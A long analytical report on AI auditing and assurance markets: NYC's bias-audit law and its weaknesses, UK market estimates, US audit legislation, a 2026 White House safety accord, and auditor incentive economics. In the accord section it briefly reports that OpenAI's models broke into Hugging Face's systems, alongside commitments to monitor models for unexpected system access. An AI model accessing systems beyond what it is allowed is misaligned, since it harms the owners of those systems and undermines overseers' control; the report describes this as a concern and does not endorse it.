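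Some entries may contain information that a firm has good reason to keep private. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and let the company publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Amodei has said that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects such decisions to be political and commercial. To limit this, Charnock, Williams and their co-authors would have the evaluator control the text and tell readers whether anything removed affects the conclusions.

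## New York City's required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Audits must use the same metric, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Employers that use certain hiring tools must publish the results on their websites. The law is therefore a test of how far one compulsory metric can make audit results comparable.

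### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers automated tools that help employers screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer or employment agency can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law applies to jobs based at a New York office at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to one. Employers are responsible for complying, though a vendor can commission an audit for its customers to use.

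The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios.

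The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio. It must also publish how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool at least ten business days before doing so.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. An employer that fails to audit the tool or publish the results faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

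### One formula, different results

The ratio at the median can differ greatly from the ratio at an employer's own cut-off. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 480 women and 520 men score above the median. The published ratio is 48% divided by 52%, or 0.92. But the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, who are 60 women and 140 men. The ratio for interviews is 6% divided by 14%, or 0.43, and the employer doesn't have to publish it.

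#### Whose applicants?

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has treated real applicants. They can combine records from several employers, even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of one employer's 200 female applicants and 80 of its 200 male applicants, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.50. At other employers, the same tool selects 2,000 of 5,000 women and 2,000 of 5,000 men. When all the applicants are combined, the ratio is 0.98, and the first employer can publish that figure as its audit result.

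*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits in 44 reports, all that the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses.

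If there is too little historical data, an auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

#### Missing people

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't allow auditors to infer an applicant's sex or race, so the calculation excludes people who don't state them. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

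An example in DCWP's rule can be used to calculate how much leaving out people of unknown sex or race could affect an audit's results. In the example, a tool selects 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.98. The auditor leaves out 250 people because their sex or race is unknown. The ratio would be 0.81 if all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, and 1.17 if they were all women whom it selected.

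Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing. If everyone missing belonged to the same group, which is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others.

#### Small groups and chance

If a tool selects 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.60, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if the employer had picked 13 of the 30 candidates at random, three or fewer women would have been selected about 26% of the time.

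Another tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 425 of 1,000 women. Its ratio of 0.85 is above four-fifths. But if the employer had drawn 925 names at random, the chance of selecting 425 or fewer women would have been less than 1 in 2,000. A reader who saw only the ratios would suspect the first tool, although the evidence of a real difference is much stronger for the second. DCWP sets no test of statistical significance, but readers can do this calculation because employers must publish the number of applicants in each group.

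An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the report gives the group's size and rate. This cut-off is a poor guide to reliability, because the effect of chance on a ratio depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. In another of DCWP's examples, four of 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, or 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must calculate their ratio. Two of the four have high scores, which gives a ratio of 0.67, and one more high score would have raised it to 1.00. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900.

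Auditors also interpreted the formula differently. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when identifying the highest rate.

Auditors also make choices that the formula doesn't cover. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

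### Employers decide whether the law applies

Under DCWP's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight could therefore conclude that it is exempt, while another that gives the same tool's score slightly more weight could have to publish an audit.

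For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

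The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about sectors such as warehouse work. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which may have raised the rate. But the students couldn't see notices that employers sent only after someone applied, and they may have missed reports on obscure pages.

Some of the other 95% may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

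### Audits that employers don't publish

Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found, all but nine were favourable, at 0.8 or above. The tools may have treated groups similarly, but interviews with people in the audit industry suggest another explanation.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed auditors about their experience of the law. Some thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Auditors also had trouble getting data and worried that the law's room for interpretation would let bad actors choose favourable results. The interviews can't establish how often any of this happens, and auditors have a commercial interest in stronger rules.

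Employers have a reason to hide an unfavourable audit. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 doesn't break Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use the ratio as evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, and a lawsuit could cost much more. They found that one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website before their study began, though they don't know why.

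Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection looks less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier study, and the ratios were independent, about 42% of audits would have at least one that low. Neither study's figure covers the audits that employers kept private.

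### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies on complaints to find violations. It asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer never disclosed a tool is unlikely to know either. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which DCWP had taken action under the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks on employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

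DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCWP had received only two complaints, but the city directed only three of the staff's 12 test calls to the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

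DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

#### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at the agency. It names automated decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine wanted to enforce existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy.

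These changes give DCWP more capacity to investigate but don't alter what an audit measures. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the original law, the rule and the 2023 guide.

### Scope, enforcement or the metric?

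The law's narrow scope is probably the main reason so few employers publish audits. The definition makes it easy to claim an exemption, and nearly all the employers that replied to Wright and colleagues claimed one. But only 26 replied, and they had an obvious reason to say the law didn't apply.

The direct evidence is stronger for weak enforcement, because the Comptroller's staff found many possible violations that DCWP had missed. The two problems also make each other worse. To prove that an employer should have published an audit, DCWP may have to show how much weight the employer's recruiters gave to a score. We can't say how many missing reports each problem accounts for, because nobody knows how many employers use tools that the law covers.

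A poor metric helps explain why the published reports are hard to compare, especially when the scoring rate is a weak indicator of who got an interview. But much of the difficulty comes from the data. Replacing the impact ratio with a comparison of error rates wouldn't reveal the sex of applicants for whom it wasn't recorded, or separate one employer's records from another's. A poor metric also doesn't explain why an employer that considers itself exempt publishes nothing.

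Stricter enforcement alone would therefore produce more reports without making them much more comparable.

### Are flawed ratios better than none?

There is a good case for publishing the ratios anyway. Without the law, Gerchick and colleagues would have had far fewer audits to criticise, and applicants would have even less information about the tools. The 53% figure shows that many employers publish unfavourable results. A low ratio gives a regulator or buyer a reason to ask questions, even if its cause is uncertain.

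Readers may trust the reports too much. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green. An applicant might be better off with no report than with a reassuring one based on invented scores.

A report on an employer's own applicants, with the number in each group, is much more useful. If two employers published such reports, a reader could compare their selection rates and allow for chance, though differences in the jobs or applicants might still explain a gap.

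Some improvements wouldn't require a new metric. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. They also want each report to identify the tool's version and the dates of the data. Old reports should stay online, they argue, because some employers had replaced theirs with new ones at the same web address. The city could also require employers that use pooled data to publish their own ratio beside the combined one. In the earlier example, readers would see both 0.50 and 0.98.

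## The size of the market and where demand comes from

Employers in New York buy bias audits because a law requires them. Other firms buy AI assurance because a customer, insurer or investor has asked for it, or because they worry about their reputation. The British government has estimated the size of the market, but its figures include consulting, training and software as well as audits.

### What the British figures count

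DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it).

The £1 billion figure is gross value added, which is smaller than sales, and some readers have confused the two. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) describes the figure as revenues; ICAEW is an accountancy body whose members sell assurance. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts 2024 revenue across Britain's whole AI sector at £23.9 billion and gross value added at £11.8 billion. At the same ratio, assurance firms' sales would have been about £2 billion.

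Of the 524 firms, 84 specialised in AI assurance, and they contributed £0.36 billion of the total. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were "in-house adopters". DSIT left out universities and charities because they don't sell services commercially. The specialists and developers employed 96% of the workforce, so the other 215 firms had about 500 people between them, an average of two or three each.

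An employer looking for an independent assessor therefore has much less choice than the headline figure suggests. AI developers are the largest group of suppliers and are also among the main customers. It is also hard to decide how much of a developer's work counts as assurance, since the same engineer may both build and test a model.

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the size of the market. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists what appears to be this project, worth £159,725 and due to end in March 2024. Frontier's report is dated May 2024, so DSIT's current figure for 2024 can't cover the whole year. Other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviewed 30 more and held focus groups with 35 members of the public. Their work provides evidence about demand but doesn't show the number of suppliers.

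DSIT compares the 84 specialists with the 17 found in an earlier government study and concludes that the market has grown significantly. Some of the increase in the count may come from a more thorough search or a broader definition.

#### Why DSIT also counts 161 firms

DSIT's 2025 roadmap refers both to more than 524 companies "operating in the market" and to 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, without explaining how the two figures relate. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes foreign companies that sell in Britain. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* found that only 48% of firms providing cyber security for AI in the UK, a related market, had their headquarters there. If the larger figure does include foreign companies, the equivalent share for AI assurance would be 31%. If all 84 specialists are among the 161, they make up just over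 half of the British firms.

There is no sound estimate from another country to compare with these. DSIT says that Britain's market is larger, relative to GDP, than those of the United States, Germany and France, but gives no figures for the other three. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) forecasts a world market of $276 billion in 2030, but for a broader category, "AI assurance technologies", which includes products for making AI systems secure and for aligning them with people's intentions.

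### Two forecasts for 2035

DSIT's 2024 study estimated that the UK AI assurance market could be worth £6.53 billion by 2035, and its roadmap a year later said it could be worth £18.8 billion. The market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 18.5% a year to reach the first figure and about 30.5% a year to reach the second.

The lower forecast assumes that growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers in the market remain, according to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. The higher forecast, £18.8 billion, assumes that the UK overcomes barriers to the widespread adoption of AI. Wider adoption should increase demand for assurance, since firms buy it for AI they already use or plan to use. DSIT's roadmap gives this condition but not the calculation, so the higher figure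 is better read as an optimistic scenario than as a prediction.

£18.8 billion is 1.6 times the whole British AI sector's gross value added in 2024. Reaching that figure is possible, since the sector's gross value added doubled between 2023 and 2024, but few industries grow that fast for a decade. DSIT also has an incentive to be optimistic because it is trying to build the assurance industry.

The 2024 study also estimated that customers might spend an additional £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion a year. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so this estimate of unmet demand is imprecise.

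### Customers and their contracts

Customers have a direct reason to ask for assurance because they will have to deal with any problems in the AI systems they buy. techUK, which represents some assurance firms, reports that procurement teams are beginning to make AI governance a contractual obligation, but doesn't say how many.

Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Defence and security bodies wanted assurance because mistakes could kill people, internal policies required it and they wanted to check AI vendors' claims. They hired outsiders when they lacked the skills or staff, wanted an independent test or expected to save money.

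British police outsourced tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. An intelligence organisation, by contrast, did most of its own assurance and used outside tools only for a few specialist tasks. National security bodies had started using AI before there was much of an assurance market, and they had the expertise to build their own tools. Better-informed customers may therefore buy less assurance from outsiders, even if they do more assurance overall.

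Demand was limited because buyers were confused about what assurance firms offered, had trouble sharing secret information and faced slow procurement. Some police organisations couldn't describe their needs to the whole market, so they went back to a handful of companies that had already passed security checks. One interviewee said that people in defence saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and buyers in other sectors have fewer secrets to protect.

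A customer can make vendors' results comparable by specifying the test data and metric in its contracts, but many customers may not know what to ask for. In DSIT's survey, 98% of respondents were familiar with risk assessments, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming.

Governments can increase demand for assurance because they buy so much. DSIT said in 2024 that it wanted to build its questionnaire, *AI Management Essentials*, into government procurement. That would give public buyers standard answers about a vendor's management but not its product. Britain's Ministry of Defence has gone further with its Model Arena, in which suppliers competitively test and demonstrate their models for defence uses. One official wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers to test against them, and the government to check the results itself or through a third party.

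### Insurers

An insurer that covers a vendor against claims loses money if it relies on a poor assessment, so it has a reason to care about the assessment's quality. Insurers can make an assessment a condition of cover, charge less for a good result or refuse to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A vendor whose policy has this exclusion may have to buy separate cover, and the insurer selling it may want evidence about the product first. The start-up behind AIUC-1 sells certification and insurance together for this reason.

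Suppose an insurer estimates that the screening vendor has a 2% chance each year of facing a discrimination claim costing £2 million. The expected cost is £40,000 a year. If vendors that pass a particular audit have half the risk, the insurer could take up to £20,000 off the premium. An audit costing £15,000 would then pay for itself, but one costing £50,000 would need another justification.

The insurer must first find out whether passing the audit halves the risk. To do that, it needs claims records from many vendors, some that passed the same audit and some that did not. If every vendor commissions a different audit, the insurer can't build up those records and will have little basis for a discount. Frequent changes to AI products add to the difficulty, because last year's claims may concern a system that no longer exists.

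techUK, which reports that insurers already consider assurance, offers no evidence that firms with it make fewer claims. Insurance may become an important source of demand, but so far the reasoning is more convincing than the evidence.

### Investors and reputation

An investor may ask for assurance before buying a stake in an AI company. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that assurance can signal to investors that a company has reduced the risk of expensive or embarrassing failures, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. That is a reason a company might want assurance, but it isn't evidence that investors pay more for companies that have it. The results may stay private, since neither the investor nor the company has much reason to show them to customers or competitors.

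DSIT found that most buyers of assurance were trying to protect their reputations. A company worried about its image can have little reason to choose a rigorous audit, because it would usually prefer a favourable report to a thorough one. Such a company may also concentrate on harms that make headlines. The business leaders in DSIT's research focused mainly on physical, economic and psychological harm.

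The public puts little pressure on firms to choose better assurance. People in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and didn't always want to know how the assurance worked. They did care who carried it out, and didn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. This gives vendors a reason to hire a well-known outside firm, even if its methods aren't the best.

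### American laws on auditing leading developers

Laws can create demand even where customers don't ask for assurance. DSIT noted that British buyers were increasingly looking to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they sought assurance. In 2026, several American states turned their attention to the developers of the most capable models.

Much of the American debate concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would check whether an AI developer follows safety standards or the law. The non-profit Fathom has campaigned for states to recognise IVOs. It backed an early version of California's SB 813, which offered companies some legal protection in return for voluntary certification. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom planned a new version with a different kind of protection.

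Legal protection would give companies a strong reason to take part. But a company that mainly wanted the protection would have little reason to choose a stricter IVO than necessary, so the scheme would depend heavily on the standards IVOs had to apply.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws that three states had passed on the subject by October 2026.

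| State | What the law does | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires developers of leading models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication | Creates customers |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for IVOs, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits | Controls who can sell audits and how they work |
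| Virginia (HB 797) | Tells a state commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation | None yet; a licensing bill could follow in 2027 |

The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on them, so it is not a neutral judge of their prospects. California's two bills began separately. In June, their sponsors agreed to make them work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

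Illinois has created demand for audits before there is an agreed way to do them, while California is starting with the standards. The two approaches could complement each other if developers chose California's standards for their Illinois audits, but nothing obliges them to.

#### The federal proposal

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. It would require developers of leading models to undergo independent audits every six months if their revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year, according to the news digest Your AI Reference (2026). These developers would also have to publish their plans for managing risks. In exchange, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI, though they could still regulate its use.

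IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the federal draft's audit requirement builds on Illinois's. The draft could therefore copy the main feature of the Illinois law while suspending the law itself. For supporters of state regulation, an important question is whether the federal audits would be at least as demanding as those in Illinois. Congress had passed no such audit requirement by early December 2026.

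Even a strict federal law would add few customers to the market. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost $1 million or more. If ten developers each bought two such audits a year, they would spend about $20 million, far less than the £1.01 billion that DSIT estimated for Britain alone. Such a law could matter a great deal for safety, but most market growth would have to come from ordinary AI products.

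### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) summarises the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

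| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

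The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that says one purpose is to ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a serious concern after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems earlier in the year.

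Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no audit report a year later.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees must review compliance by the day those standards are due, so some may have only a few days of evidence, or none.

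The standards are also internal, so if each company writes its own, the six auditors could work to six sets of criteria. One company might promise to record everything its AI agents do, and another to check only a sample. Both could get favourable reports, just as two vendors with different targets can both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The commitment to hire an auditor to "monitor" safety also leaves open whether the auditor will reach a conclusion that outsiders can read.

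The accord could still have an effect. It covers several of the most important developers, and a company that publicly agreed to a date would be embarrassed to miss it. An auditor who starts in January may also influence the standards while the company is still writing them, but an auditor who helps write them will be less independent when judging them. The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

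### Do required audits have to be good ones?

Suppose a law requires an annual audit but sets no minimum amount of work. One auditor offers a three-week review for $400,000, and another offers six months of testing and interviews for $1.5 million. Both would satisfy the law. The longer audit costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing, so a developer has two reasons to choose the shorter one.

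New York's bias audits suggest that companies required to buy an audit don't necessarily want to learn from it. At least one audit used random scores, and some employers paid for audits they never published.

The Transparency Coalition expects auditors to keep standards high to protect their reputations. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The collapse was a warning to other auditors, but the risk to its reputation hadn't made Andersen careful enough, and investors had already lost their money. Reputation may work even less well in AI, where it can be hard to tell whether a fault was there during the audit or came with a later update.

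Another difficulty is that even a conscientious auditor may lack good methods, and a strict legal requirement can't fix that immediately. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

There is a good argument for requiring audits anyway. Auditors need customers before they can train staff and improve their methods, and developers may never volunteer for an audit that could hurt them. Early reports, like those in New York, also reveal faults that lawmakers can correct.

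Whether a mandate produces useful audits depends more on the rules that accompany it than on the obligation to buy an audit. Illinois's rules on access and publication make a superficial audit easier to spot. If the state also adopted detailed criteria, auditors would have to compete more on price and competence and less on how little they would examine. The White House accord's dated commitments include neither shared criteria nor a requirement to publish the auditor's findings, so companies have more room to choose the cheapest acceptable audit.

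### Can voluntary demand grow without comparable results?

Frontier Economics identified four reasons why Britain's market is smaller than it could be: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. Each can affect the screening vendors.

An information asymmetry exists when a seller knows more than a buyer. Suppose a thorough audit costs a vendor £40,000 and a superficial one costs £10,000. If customers can't tell the reports apart, either might bring in £25,000 of extra profit before audit costs. The vendor would then lose £15,000 on the thorough audit and make £15,000 on the superficial one. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. Sellers of good products may withdraw when buyers can't recognise quality.

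Vendors may buy less assurance than would be best for everyone, because some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it (a positive externality). For example, job applicants gain if an audit leads a vendor to fix an unfair hiring tool, but they don't contribute to the audit's cost. Uncertainty also encourages vendors to wait, because a new law or a new model could make this year's audit useless. There can also be a coordination failure, in which everyone would benefit from a common method but nobody wants to adopt it first.

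Comparable results would directly help with the first and last of these problems but would do less about the other two. An employer that could identify the fairer tool might still ignore applicants' interests if fairness didn't affect its own costs.

Sales of AI assurance can grow without comparable assessment results, and probably will. A firm can buy advice, staff training or monitoring software to improve its own product without showing the results to anyone else. An expert buyer, such as the intelligence organisation that Karner and colleagues describe, can judge the evidence for itself. DSIT's £1.01 billion figure includes advice and technical tools, so the market could reach either forecast even if ordinary buyers still couldn't compare two vendors.

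Comparable results matter most in the sale of independent reports to people who can't check them. These customers could have more influence if they agreed on what to ask for. If ten employers each asked a screening vendor for a different £20,000 bias test, the vendor would have to spend £200,000 to meet every request, and might refuse some or raise its prices. If the employers agreed on one test, with the same data and metric, the vendor could pay for it once and send all ten the result. A competing vendor that wanted their business would then have a good reason to take the same test.

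## Who pays auditors and who supervises them

Even if employers agree on one bias test, the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor who runs it. The vendor wants a good result, so an auditor whose income depends on the vendor has a reason to be lenient. Customers who can't judge an audit's quality also won't pay extra for a better one.

### Why thorough audits lose money

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose the values owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from £0 to £20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of £10,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that. Those cars are worth an average of £5,000 to their owners and £7,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay £10,000. If the price falls to £7,500, the better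 cars leave the market and the average remaining car is worth only £5,625 to a buyer. At every price, the cars on offer are worth less than that price to buyers on average, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Audits can follow the same pattern. Suppose auditors offer employers three kinds of audit, in equal numbers, that look the same from outside.

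| Audit | Cost to the auditor | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Standard | £25,000 | £30,000 |
| Superficial | £10,000 | £15,000 |

An employer who can't tell thorough, standard and superficial audits apart will pay up to their average value, £35,000. This doesn't cover the cost of a thorough audit, so auditors stop offering it. The average value of the other two is £22,500, which is less than a standard audit costs, so only the superficial audit remains. Employers would have paid enough for the thorough audit if they could have recognised it.

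Unlike car owners, auditors can also respond by doing less work. An auditor who charges £35,000 for a superficial audit keeps £25,000. Better work mostly raises the reputation of audits in general, so the auditor who does it gets little of the benefit.

Certification can help buyers recognise quality, but Akerlof pointed out that the certifier must be credible. Employers want audits because they can't judge AI tools themselves, but they have the same difficulty judging the audits.

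### Why auditors gain from leniency

Suppose an auditor earns £10,000 a year in profit from a screening vendor and expects to keep the work for five years. A critical report would probably lose the client, which would cost the auditor £50,000. If a falsely favourable report carries a 2% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost £500,000 in fines and lost business, the expected cost of writing one is £10,000.

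An auditor can be lenient without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the vendor's choice of test data, or reporting an impact ratio of 0.81 as a pass without giving the margin of error. Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a client may be unconscious.

Vendors can benefit from hiring lenient auditors partly because their customers, the employers, cannot recognise a lenient report. If employers could, such a report would be worthless to the vendor, who would then have to hire a stricter auditor.

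Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays a rater affects its ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

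Assessors of leading AI developers can also lose access. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need a developer's cooperation to see its future models. Even an assessor who takes no money from the developer could therefore be reluctant to publish a damaging finding.

### The pollution trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

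Auditors often charged too little to have done the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

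- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, which averaged 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

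Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only 21,000, so the higher fee alone didn't make honest work more profitable.

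Plants under the new system also emitted 28% less pollution than plants in the other group when the researchers measured both about six months after the last audits. This figure comes from *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

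The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped separately, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

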